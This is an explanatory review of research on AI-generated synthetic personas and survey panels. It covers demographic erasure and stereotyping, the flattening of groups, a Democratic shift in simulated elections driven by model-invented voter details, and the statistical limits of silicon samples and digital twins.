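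Shieh and colleagues also report much larger differences for particular groups and models. In Claude 2.0's stories, Latino boys were about 1,300 times as likely to be struggling students as star students. Ratios this large depend on very small counts in the star role, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

The stories also often made these characters foreigners. Maria had just moved from Mexico and was struggling in Spanish class, despite being a native speaker. Priya, a new software developer from India, needed John's help adjusting to American work culture.

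### Marked words and othering

Linguists call a category "marked" when people name it because it departs from an assumed default. For example, people say "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse". Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky turned this idea into a test for language models in *Marked Personas* (2023). *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as finding words that a model uses significantly more often for a marked group than for an unmarked one, with white people and men as the unmarked groups.

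Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, used this version of the test:

δ = [ln(a / (N₁ + P − a)) − ln(b / (N₂ + P − b))] / √(1/a + 1/b)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of words in the two groups' texts, and P is the number in the whole collection. The values a and b are the word's counts in the two groups, each added to its count in the whole collection. This addition keeps rare words from producing extreme scores. A score above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. Suppose the collection consists of two groups' texts with 10,000 words each, and "community" appears 60 times in one and 20 times in the other. Then a = 140, b = 100 and P = 20,000, which gives a score of about 2.6.

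Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 126 people in the United States six questions, such as "Please describe yourself." GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions as personas matched to each person. Each model received four prompts per person, ranging from race alone to a full profile that also included age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

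The marked words included "resilience" and "jazz" for Black personas, "immigrant" and "kimchi" for Asian personas, and "abuela" and "salsa" for Hispanic personas. The people these personas represented wrote more about work, family and daily life. In their preprint, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2025) describe a Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects. She wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate and spending too much time in doctors' offices. When given only her race and age, GPT-4o wrote about the spirit of her ancestors and evenings of jazz. When given her full profile, it mentioned engineering but made resilience one of her defining traits.

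Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this pattern algorithmic othering, in which the personas' race is very visible but the people seem less real. One weakness is that the models' prompts stated a race and the questions to people did not, so some marked words, such as "black" and "asian", may just repeat the prompt. Repetition doesn't explain the mentions of kimchi, however, and the white personas' prompts also stated a race.

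The personas for minority groups were also more alike. These are the diversity scores when the prompt gave only race:

| Group | AI personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The scores are supposed to be average distances in meaning, which can't exceed about 1.05 for groups of more than 20 texts, so the published figures must use a different scale. Groups can still be compared if the scale is the same throughout. Personas described only by race unsurprisingly varied less than real people with different ages and jobs, but the white personas had equally little information and varied much more than the other personas.

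The AI personas also sounded more positive than the people in every group. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues see this as benevolent bias, in which praise for strength or heritage hides a stereotype. On one of their two measures of sentiment, the gap was largest for Hispanic personas (0.81, against 0.48 for Hispanic people), but it was smaller for Asian personas than for white ones. Some of the extra positivity is probably the general cheerfulness of chat models, also seen in the coffee-machine customers in Mohammadi's study.

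Lutz and colleagues found similar differences in five open models, after removing words that repeated the prompt. Nonbinary personas had the least varied self-descriptions and the most marked words, and Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also scored poorly on both measures. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

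If the transit agency told GPT-4o to make 112 of the 826 personas Black, to match the census, doing so would fix the erasure. But the new personas might well resemble each other and talk more about their heritage than about bus service.

### Flattened and misportrayed groups

A portrayal can also be wrong without an obvious stereotype. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) define misportrayal as answers that are closer to what outsiders imagine a group would say than to what its members say. Flattening means that the answers vary less than the members' own answers.

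They tested both with 3,200 people and four chat models. For each of 16 identities, members of the group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Each model also answered each question 100 times in the role of a member. They then used six measures to check whether the model's answers were closer to those of the members or the outsiders.

When four models were asked what it is like to have a particular identity in America, their answers as a white person were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to white people's own in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures per model). The count was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began with a remark about not being able to see the border. The result for white people shows that misportrayal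 is not limited to minorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely write about being white, so much of the text that mentions whiteness comes from others.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually used only three of the five possible categories. When answering as nonbinary people, the models often described having their pronouns ignored, while actual nonbinary participants also talked about using more than one set of pronouns and about disagreements over who counts as nonbinary.

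Cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training a base model, is lowest when the model matches the mix of opinions in its training text. Suppose 70% of a group's writers hold one opinion and 30% hold another. A model that predicts a 70/30 split has an average cross-entropy of 0.61, while one that predicts 99/1 has a worse score of 1.39. Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to cross-entropy because it rewards likely text, but this example makes their explanation doubtful. A base model could still flatten a group if it was trained on little text by the group's members, but they did not test a base model.

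Wang and colleagues' results suggest that flattening can occur without preference tuning. One of their four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was fine-tuned on examples without moralizing answers, and they say it had not gone through alignment. Its answers were also flatter than people's.

### Which population to compare with

Calling 0.05% too low requires some idea of the right number. The table shows how many of 826 personas would be Black under different benchmarks, and how many would belong to a group that makes up 1% of the population.

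| Benchmark | Black personas | Personas from a 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| US census shares | 112 | 8 |
| Equal shares for seven racial groups | 118 | 118 |
| Coverage | At least 1 | At least 1 |

Census shares make sense for estimating a national total, but using them requires choosing a country. Shieh and colleagues could use the US census because their prompts asked for Americans. Amidei and colleagues' prompt didn't name a country, and their questionnaires were modeled on students in Spain, where the census doesn't ask about race. Matching official statistics can also reproduce an existing inequality, as an image search for "CEO" would if its results matched the demographics of actual CEOs.

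Equal shares are better for comparing groups, because eight personas are too few to show much about any group. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited between 21 and 28 people from each of five racial groups for this reason. But with equal shares, the overall result no longer describes the country unless the researchers reweight it. Researchers also have to choose which groups to include. According to Packt Hub's notes on Crawford's 2017 talk, Crawford raised a similar problem with technical fixes for biased data, asking who decides what is "neutral".

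Coverage matters most when the aim is to find problems, such as a ticket machine that blind riders can't use. One persona from the affected group may be enough to reveal the problem, so the group's exact proportion hardly matters. But at the rate GPT-4o generates Black personas, a synthetic population would need about 6,000 personas to have a 95% chance of including even one Black person.

Coverage doesn't always require demographic labels. Wang and colleagues measured coverage as the number of clearly different answers a model gives. For three of the four models, random personas with details such as pets and favorite meals produced the most distinct answers. The researchers prefer such personas when the aim is only to get more ideas, because prompting by race or gender can suggest that these traits determine how a person thinks.

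The remaining option is to judge a synthetic population by the task it is used for. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues argue for this in *Whose Personae?*, after reviewing 63 papers from leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. In 27 of the papers, the personas were meant to represent an undifferentiated "general population", and only 22 papers discussed whether their personas were representative. In 38, the setting was entirely artificial and unlikely to resemble how people use chatbots. Gender appeared in 25 papers and race or ethnicity in 17, but disability in only five.

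Batzner and colleagues recommend defining the task, then the population, and then basing the personas on real data about that population. Their review covers only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so it leaves out much of market research and social science. Still, it suggests that many researchers never choose a benchmark.

It seems best to start by asking whether a synthetic population fits its task, because the task determines whether census shares, equal shares or coverage is appropriate. The weakness of this standard is that whoever commissions the population also defines the task. A company that asks for "typical customers" may have excluded people before the model generates anyone. Naming the relevant groups beforehand makes such an exclusion easier to notice.

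### When narrowing is harmless

Wang and colleagues accept that condensing knowledge into a few answers isn't harmful in itself and can be part of what makes a language model useful. A researcher checking whether a question is confusing may need only a few personas, and a population for testing a retirement product should probably have few people in their twenties. When Wang and colleagues asked models to judge whether a message was offensive, the answers differed little between identities and showed no clear misportrayal, so a narrow set of personas might do little damage in that task.

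Names can affect how a model answers. Wang and colleagues found that names associated with Black Americans often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black" did. But repeated names could also be harmless. A survey with 826 people named Marcus could still get the right answers if the name doesn't affect anything else. A simple check is to rerun the survey with the names shuffled and the rest of each profile unchanged, and see whether the results change.

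### Speaking for people

Wang and colleagues connect simulated participants to a long history of outsiders speaking for others. Caretakers and relatives have promoted medical treatment for autism while autistic people asked for accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people. Wang and colleagues argue that even if future models overcame their technical limits, researchers would still have to justify whom they excluded from taking part.

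Even a simulation that perfectly predicted a blind rider's survey answers wouldn't let that rider object to the questions, raise a problem nobody had thought of, or refuse to take part. Ordinary surveys give people limited influence too, and many organizations consult nobody. Wang and colleagues therefore still see a case for simulation when it supplements human participants, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when the material could distress people.

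How strong the objection is depends largely on what the simulation replaces. If the transit agency would have interviewed 50 blind riders, those riders lose their chance to be heard. They lose much less if the agency would have asked nobody, though cheap simulations could make future interviews look like an unnecessary expense.

In September 2026, Kutzner and colleagues proposed turning some of these concerns into measurements. Four of the seven authors work at Artificial Societies, a company that simulates populations with AI. They borrow three kinds of justice from research on the transition to clean energy:

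| Kind of justice | Original concern | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Who gets the costs and benefits | How prediction errors differ between groups |
| Procedural | Who takes part in decisions, and how | Records of the model, prompts, personas and human comparison data |
| Recognition | Whose situation is acknowledged | Whether answers within each group vary as much as people's do |

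One example is an electricity tariff that encourages people to charge their cars when renewable power is plentiful. A simulation could predict the total change in charging correctly but overstate the change among low-income households and renters. The supplier might then adopt a tariff that mainly benefits people with a charger at home. In this case, grouping people by access to a private charger is probably more useful than grouping them by a standard demographic category.

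Measuring variation within a group requires at least two people, and measuring prediction error requires at least one, so neither measure could be calculated for Black people in most of GPT-4o's populations. An audit would therefore have to count the people in each group first and treat a missing group as a failure. Kutzner and colleagues partly address this by requiring researchers to disclose any relevant group for which they can't make a comparison.

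The procedural measure is also narrower than the idea it comes from. Good records let outsiders check a simulation and challenge its results, but they don't give the people it represents any part in the decision. Kutzner and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture only some aspects of justice and can't show that using a synthetic population is fair.

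## Elections simulated with increasingly detailed invented voters

A US presidential election has an official result in every state, so researchers can check whether a synthetic population votes as real people did. Li and colleagues used these results to test whether the details a model invents about people change how those people vote. They started with bare census profiles, had language models add more and more detail, and simulated the same elections with each version.

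### Four versions of one voter

Li and colleagues drew each profile's age, sex, race and state together, so that combinations of them appear about as often as in the real population. The paper illustrates the four versions with a 32-year-old woman in Texas:

| Version | What the model adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Census only | Nothing | Female, 32, Hispanic, Texas |
| Objective | Ancestry, education, job, income, marital status, health insurance and similar items | Mexican ancestry, studied business administration, works as a financial analyst |
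| Subjective | The objective items plus personality, habits, lifestyle, religion, ideology and party | Moderate, independent, lives quietly, corrects people's grammar |
| Descriptive | A free description in prose | Elena Moreno, who grew up speaking Spanish and has a strong connection to her heritage |

The instructions asked for realistic, diverse and unbiased personas, so any lean in them appeared despite a request to avoid it.

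Six open models wrote personas from 1,000 census profiles per state: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Athene 70B, Nemotron 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 2.5 72B. At three versions per model for each profile, 48,000 profiles would yield 864,000 personas, which is consistent with the roughly one million that Li and colleagues released.

To simulate an election, the researchers gave a model one persona at a time, told it to be objective and faithful to the persona, and had it pick a candidate from a list. They then counted the votes in each state. Several other prompt wordings that encouraged neutrality made little difference.

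### The alignment score

Li and colleagues measured accuracy with a score from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues' *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compares the answers of a model with those of a human population:

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where moving everyone by one answer counts as 1. With two candidates, N − 1 is 1 and W is the difference in one candidate's share. If 60% of simulated voters and 48% of real voters choose the Democrat, W is 0.12 and the score is 0.88.

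The distance matters when a question has more than two answers in a natural order. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and every real respondent says "a great deal". A model that always picks the second answer scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

A simulation can score high and still forecast an election poorly. The simulation above that scored 0.88 predicted the wrong winner in its state. Predicting an even split in a state that voted 60 to 40 would score 0.90 without using any information about the voters. The score also doesn't show whether an error favored Democrats or Republicans.

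### The shift towards the Democrats

Li and colleagues simulated the 2024 election with Llama 3.1 70B, which both wrote the personas and answered for them. Personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. As the model supplied more of each profile, the vote moved towards the Democrats. With descriptions the model wrote freely, Kamala Harris won every state, whereas Donald Trump won 31 states in the real election.

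The simulations of 2016 and 2020 moved in the same direction. The models' training data probably included those results, and Li and colleagues had thought this might make the simulations more accurate. But the model only had to predict how one person would vote, so data on who won a state may not have helped much.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain a Democratic win in every state. With 1,000 independently sampled voters, the margin of error for a state is about three percentage points. Harris won only about 26% of the vote in Wyoming, so the Democratic share there would have to rise by more than 23 points for every state to vote Democratic. The voters in all four versions also have the same ages, sexes, races and states.

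Turnout can't explain the shift either, because it affects all four versions equally. It does complicate the comparison with the official result. Census data describe residents, and about a third of eligible citizens did not vote in 2024, so a simulated population that matches the census could produce the wrong result even if every persona answered correctly.

### Personas written by one model and answered by another

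The shift could come from the personas or from the model that answers for them. Li and colleagues therefore had each of the six models answer for the personas the others wrote. They found the same kind of bias across these combinations and called it universal in simulations that use personas.

This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond one model's reading of its own text. It doesn't fully separate the two causes, because all six answering models might lean further left when given longer profiles, whatever the profiles contain. Profiles of the same length written by real people would be a useful control.

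The paper's appendix also includes an exception, in which the chat model Yi-34B leaned heavily towards the Republicans when simulating the 2020 election with census-only voters. Since those profiles contained no invented details, the lean must have come mostly from the answering model, which makes it a response error.

Newer models can also have a political lean of their own. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the 2024 election with models that give a probability for each candidate instead of writing an answer. Every run overestimated Harris's share, by two to six points on average. In a run that used only demographic attributes, every state the model got wrong was one Trump had won. A lean of that size could flip close states but not Wyoming, so it probably couldn't produce a Democratic victory in every state unless the personas also contributed.

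### Why census quotas don't prevent the shift

Matching the census doesn't constrain the details that the model adds within each group.

For example, suppose 40% of a demographic group are Democrats, and 95% of the Democrats and 10% of everyone else vote for the Democratic candidate. The candidate gets 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 10% = 44% of the group's vote. If a model labels 65% of the group's personas as Democrats, the candidate gets about 65% of the vote, even if every persona votes as a real person with that label would. Reweighting by age, sex, race and state doesn't change this result, because those shares are already correct.

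Reweighting by party would fix this example, but it requires reliable figures for each party's share of each group. It would also leave errors in religion, lifestyle and every other attribute that affects the vote. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) found that removing a few political statements from profiles of real survey respondents greatly increased ties between simulated supporters of opposing parties.

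A party label can't be the whole explanation, because the objective personas had no field for party or ideology. They did include education, job and income. Americans with college degrees have voted more Democratic than those without in recent elections, so a model that gives too many personas degrees would move the simulated vote to the left. The personas that Amidei and colleagues collected mostly had professional jobs in large cities, which suggests that this is possible. The census records education, occupation and income, so the personas are easy to check against it.

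### What the profiles contain and leave out

Li and colleagues scored the sentiment of the personas with a program called TextBlob. The text became more positive and more subjective as the models wrote more of it, and the free descriptions were significantly more positive than the tables of attributes. Some of this comes from the format, because a table entry such as "Employed" or "Bachelor's" expresses little sentiment compared with what a prose biography can express.

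Common words in the descriptions of people in Florida included "love", "proud", "family", "community", "education" and "heritage". Words about hardship, social difficulties or bad experiences were absent. Real populations include many people who are ill, in debt, lonely or angry about their circumstances, and they may well vote differently from people who are proud of their community.

Li and colleagues suggest that this positive, emotional tone helps explain the shift in the simulated vote, but they didn't test this directly. One could do so by rewriting the same descriptions to include a layoff or an unpaid medical bill, keeping the job, party and other facts unchanged, and rerunning the election. If the vote hardly moved, the tone would be a side effect of the models' writing style and not a cause of the political error.

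### Surveys and consumer choices

To see whether the problem extends beyond elections, Li and colleagues used the first 500 questions of the OpinionQA dataset. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced this dataset, which pairs multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls with the answers of thousands of Americans. The 500 questions cover 15 topics, including guns, race, privacy and trust in science.

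They calculated an alignment score for each version of the personas and ranked the topics by how much the score varied between versions. The choice of version matters more for some topics than for others, but the variance doesn't show which version was most accurate. The election simulations are therefore stronger evidence that added detail makes answers worse.

They also wrote 20 questions of their own about climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology. In one, the choice was between a $35,000 car with low emissions and a $25,000 car that emitted two-thirds more carbon dioxide. Personas with more model-written content chose the cleaner car more often. They also leaned towards liberal arts degrees over science and engineering degrees, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

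No human survey exists for these questions, so the results show that the answers changed but not whether they became less accurate. A carmaker should still worry if its estimate of demand for the cleaner car depends on how much biography a model wrote for each customer, because at least some of those estimates must be wrong.

### Tests with newer models

The closest replication, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (Li and Yao, 2026), reuses the same personas. Li and Yao had GPT-4.1 vote in the 2024 election as personas from nine states, using both the census-only profiles and the objective versions, which include details added by Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, before Harris became the candidate. The model predicted the winner in eight states with the census-only profiles but in only five with the objective ones.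 Harris's share was higher with the objective personas in all nine states.

The shift therefore persists when a newer model from another company gives the answers. This doesn't show whether newer models would write equally skewed personas, because the answering model was given the old invented details.

The census-only voters were also less realistic than eight correct winners suggest. In California, 98.2% of them chose Harris and none chose Trump, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. Counting only the two main candidates, that gives an alignment score of about 0.60, even though the simulation picked the correct winner. Every Black persona voted for Harris, and three-quarters of Native American personas voted for third-party candidates. Li and Yao also found an exaggerated Republican vote among white personas. Removing the invented details reduced one error, but GPT-4.1's simulated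 votes still depended far more on race and state than real votes do.

Tests on other subjects have had mixed results. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, asked personas which digital services they used and compared the answers with a national survey. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average error across groups defined by sex and age was 18.3 percentage points for full personas with model-written stories and 22.3 points for personas with only a sex and an age band. With the Korean model EXAONE, the errors were 15.1 and 22.1 points.

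The full personas also included a province, a job and an education drawn from official statistics, which may have helped more than the invented stories did. Even the full personas were less accurate than assuming that every group used each service at the national rate, which gave an error of 11.6 points.

Whether a detail matters may depend on how closely it relates to the question. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of persona, from bare demographics to descriptions written for a particular test, on 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The average match with human studies was between 58.7 and 59.5 for all four, on a scale from 0 to 100.

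Those averages hide a large difference in the tests of attitudes, where personas with a general description of their approach to privacy scored 71.9 and personas written for the specific test scored 54.5. One question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. The highest answer on a five-point scale was given by 461 of 759 personas with the general descriptions and 754 with the specific ones. The effective number of answers fell from about 2.5 to 1.04, so writing the specific personas had, in effect, already determined the answer.

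In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on belief in false headlines, attitudes to AI tools and support for income redistribution. They compared their own method, which takes the relevant traits from published research on people, with simpler ones that used bare demographics, model-written life stories or model-inferred traits. Their method did well on the first two subjects. Results were mixed on redistribution, the most political of the three, where some of the simpler methods did better.

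### The possible role of post-training

Li and colleagues show how invented details affect later answers, but not why the models invent those details. All six models they used had been post-trained, and they did not compare these models' personas with a base model's. The Democratic shift could therefore come from the pretraining text, supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* offers some indirect evidence, from older models answering survey questions without a persona. These are the alignment scores of two OpenAI models with Americans of different views:

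| Group | Base model (davinci) | Tuned model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model matched every group less well, but its match with conservatives fell most, so it had become more liberal. It had also become narrower, putting over 99% of the probability on one answer for most questions. The two models may differ in their original training text, and the opinions a model expresses by default don't necessarily determine the opinions it gives to invented people.

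The personas that Li and colleagues released allow a partial test of preference tuning. NVIDIA made Nemotron 70B by giving the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B more RLHF, so differences between the two models' personas would show what that extra training changed. Measuring the effect of Meta's earlier post-training, which included DPO, would also require biographies written by the base version of Llama from the same census profiles. A single model would then have to vote as both sets of personas.

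## Survey panels whose demographics are fixed in advance

In the elections that Li and colleagues simulated, the simulated vote differed most from the real vote when a model had invented most of each voter's profile. A researcher can avoid that problem by taking every profile from a real person who has already answered a survey. The panel then matches the survey respondents in age, party and home region, and the researcher can measure the remaining response error by comparing each simulated answer with the real person's answer.

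Researchers use the term "silicon sample" for survey answers that a language model generates from demographic profiles. When a profile describes one particular person in detail and the model is supposed to answer as that person, the result is often called a "digital twin".

### How the method began

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023. They gave a language model the profiles of American survey respondents and found that its answers reproduced many of the attitude patterns in the surveys, a property they called algorithmic fidelity. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, also from 2023, found that a tuned OpenAI model matched the public less well than an older base model did.

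In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo profiles from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had it answer questions about social and political groups. The answers varied too little, and they changed with the wording of the prompt and the date it was run.

### How close the averages come

Silicon samples match human data best on averages and the direction of differences. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) is an especially fair test because the researchers registered their predictions before seeing the human answers. Four of the six main predictions held for a model used as released, while five held for one model fine-tuned on survey data and all six for another.

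The untuned model correctly predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four ways of dividing respondents, but failed for ideology. In a pilot on the 2024 survey, it got the direction of ideological differences right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. Some of its predicted averages were also far off. On a question about how often residents walk, scored from 0 to 1, it predicted a mean of 0.30, but the actual mean was 0.67.

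The best-known result for individuals comes from digital twins of more than 1,000 people, built from interview transcripts. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), these twins had a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin with 85% relative accuracy matches 68% of them.

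Other digital twins have done much worse. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites 19 preregistered studies in which the correlation between twins and their human counterparts averaged about 0.2. This is compatible with the 85% figure because correlation and accuracy measure different things. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a panel that always says yes matches 70% of them but can't identify who said no.

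Simulated participants have similar strengths and weaknesses in experiments. In a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between profiles, such as those of political candidates, whose features vary at random. Researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of being chosen. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each simulated participant had the demographics of a real one and faced the same choices.

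The models often reproduced how popular each feature was and sometimes recovered the direction of its effect. They did poorly on the size of effects, differences between subgroups and individual choices, and results varied between models. Hung and colleagues regard the agreement on totals as an upper bound, since the models may have seen the published findings in training. They also deliberately avoided the most advanced models, so newer ones might do better.

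Testing on elections that haven't happened yet avoids the problem of memorized results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data with same-day polling averages in 14 races. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polling averages. The synthetic result is respectable given that the method involves no interviews. The difference is weak evidence about the two methods in general, because one extra miss of about 20 points would produce it.

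Verasight has a stake in the comparison because it sells surveys of real people, but for *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* it tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The poll recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and within subgroups.

Pew's researchers, who also rely on human surveys, were no more encouraging. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another error Smith found was near-universal answers. A panel can overstate support for a policy and still include its opponents, but if nearly everyone agrees, there are hardly any opponents to study.

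### Answers that nobody on the panel gives

An answer can disappear from a panel even if the model makes a reasonable guess for each person. Suppose everyone on a panel has a 22% chance of having visited an emergency room. "No" is the best guess for each of them, so a model that always makes the best guess will produce a panel on which nobody has visited one.

In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) found this pattern in questions that let people choose several answers. The panels had up to 500 personas, each described by four attributes, which in the United States were gender, age band, region and education. The main analysis used three questions, two US and one German, for which the panel and the human survey covered the same population. Each option was counted once for every model tested, giving 128 in total, and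 no persona chose 66 of them.

| Answer | Share of people | Models with nobody giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Named immigration as an issue (Germany) | 23.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Visited an emergency room (US) | 22.1% | 2 of 5 |
| Named government debt as an issue (Germany) | 12.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Was a victim of a crime (US) | 3.9% | 5 of 5 |
| Got married (US) | 3.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Had a child (US) | 2.5% | 5 of 5 |

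Each panel of 500 had only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, because many personas shared the same four attributes. A model gave almost the same answer each time it received the same prompt, so the panels were effectively smaller than 500. In a sample of 57 independent people, an answer with a 22% share would almost never be missing, but one with a 2.5% share would be missing about a quarter of the time. The missing parents are therefore weaker evidence than the missing hospital visits.

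Doudkin's prompt told the model to answer according to what was "typical and plausible" for the person. Removing that instruction did not reduce the number of missing answers on the question where Doudkin tested it, even though the instruction seems likely to encourage them.

When Doudkin instead had each persona estimate the probability of choosing each option, every option got some support, and the average error fell by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points on the two US questions. So the models had useful information about uncommon answers that their choices mostly didn't reflect. On the German question, which allowed at most two answers, two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to far too much, and their error rose until Doudkin scaled the probabilities down.

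Doudkin also asked the models what share of the population would choose each option, without giving them any personas. These direct estimates had an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the panels, and were more accurate in all nine comparisons. Matching a published survey therefore doesn't show that a panel can simulate people, since the same model may be able to reproduce the totals without simulating anyone.

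Personas should be most useful for subgroups. Doudkin tested this with three demographic groups whose results had not been published. Assuming that each group answered like the whole country gave an average error of 7.0 points, and neither the personas nor the direct question did better. Kim and Cho's Korean panel, described in the previous section, had larger errors than assigning every group the national rate.

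### Answers that fit the profile better than the person

To study how models use a profile, Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received attributes of each person, including personal values, and answered 15 questions on attitudes. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the answers a statistical model could predict from the profile.

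The table sets the variance of people's answers to 1. The last two figures for each model are approximations calculated from the published shares.

| Source of answers | Predicted by profile | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Demographic profiles predict only about a fifth of the variance in real people's answers, so people with the same profile disagree a lot. Within profiles, Gemini's answers had about a third as much variance as real people's, and GPT-5-mini's had about a fifth as much. But Gemini's total variance was nearly 90% of the human total, because larger differences between profiles made up for much of the missing variance within them. Checking only the total would therefore mostly miss the problem.

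Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the simulated answer far more than it determines the real person's. Running the same persona again adds little of the missing variation, since the variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the profile leaves unexplained.

Some of that human variance must be random error, since people misread questions or change their minds, but this error can't explain the difference. Even if it made up half the variance in people's answers, the profile would account for only 38% of the rest, compared with about 70% of the variance in each model's answers.

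The correlations support the same conclusion. Suchecki and Florès used the human data to estimate the average answer for people with a given profile. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with this average and GPT-5-mini's had 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the real people's own answers. But the models' answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the individuals they were supposed to represent.

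Expecting a correlation near 1 would be unfair because the profile contains too little information. If it predicts 19.2% of the variance, the best possible correlation with the real person's answers is the square root of 0.192, or about 0.44. The models fell well short of that too. A regression fitted to human answers could come close, but it would first require a survey of real people.

The models also gave some attributes too much weight. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variance in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third in people's. When the researchers withheld the most important attribute for a question, the second-ranked attribute became the most important in 13 of 15 cases. Adding detail to a profile may therefore change which attribute dominates without restoring the disagreement among people who share that attribute.

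### How gaps can grow while variety falls

Smith found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between groups, while Suchecki and Florès report that models can either exaggerate or mute the differences between personas. These findings are compatible with each other and with a loss of variety within groups, because

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

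For two groups of equal size, the variance between the averages is the square of half the gap. Suppose people under 40 rate a policy at 55 out of 100 on average and older people rate it at 45, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. Here are the real answers and two invented panels:

| | Real people | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, under 40 | 55 | 65 | 52 |
| Average, 40 and over | 45 | 35 | 48 |
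| Standard deviation within each group | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Variance within groups | 400 | 25 | 25 |
| Variance between groups | 25 | 225 | 4 |
| Total variance | 425 | 250 | 29 |
| Gap in points | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| Gap in within-group standard deviations | 0.5 | 6 | 0.8 |

All three have an overall average of 50. In Panel A, the gap between the groups has tripled, even though answers vary much less within each group and overall. In Panel B, the gap has shrunk to 4 points, but it is larger than the real one when measured in standard deviations because people within each group agree so closely. Two researchers could therefore both calculate correctly and disagree about whether Panel B understates or exaggerates the group difference.

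The problem is even harder to see with yes-or-no questions. Consider again the policy backed by 70% of younger people and 40% of older people, for a total of 55%. If a model answered 95% and 15%, the total would still be 55%. The overall variance would also stay at 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, because for a yes-or-no question it depends only on the total. But the part of that variance within the groups would fall from 0.225 to 0.0875. So once the totals match on such a question, comparing the overall variance of a simulated survey with that of a real one adds no information.

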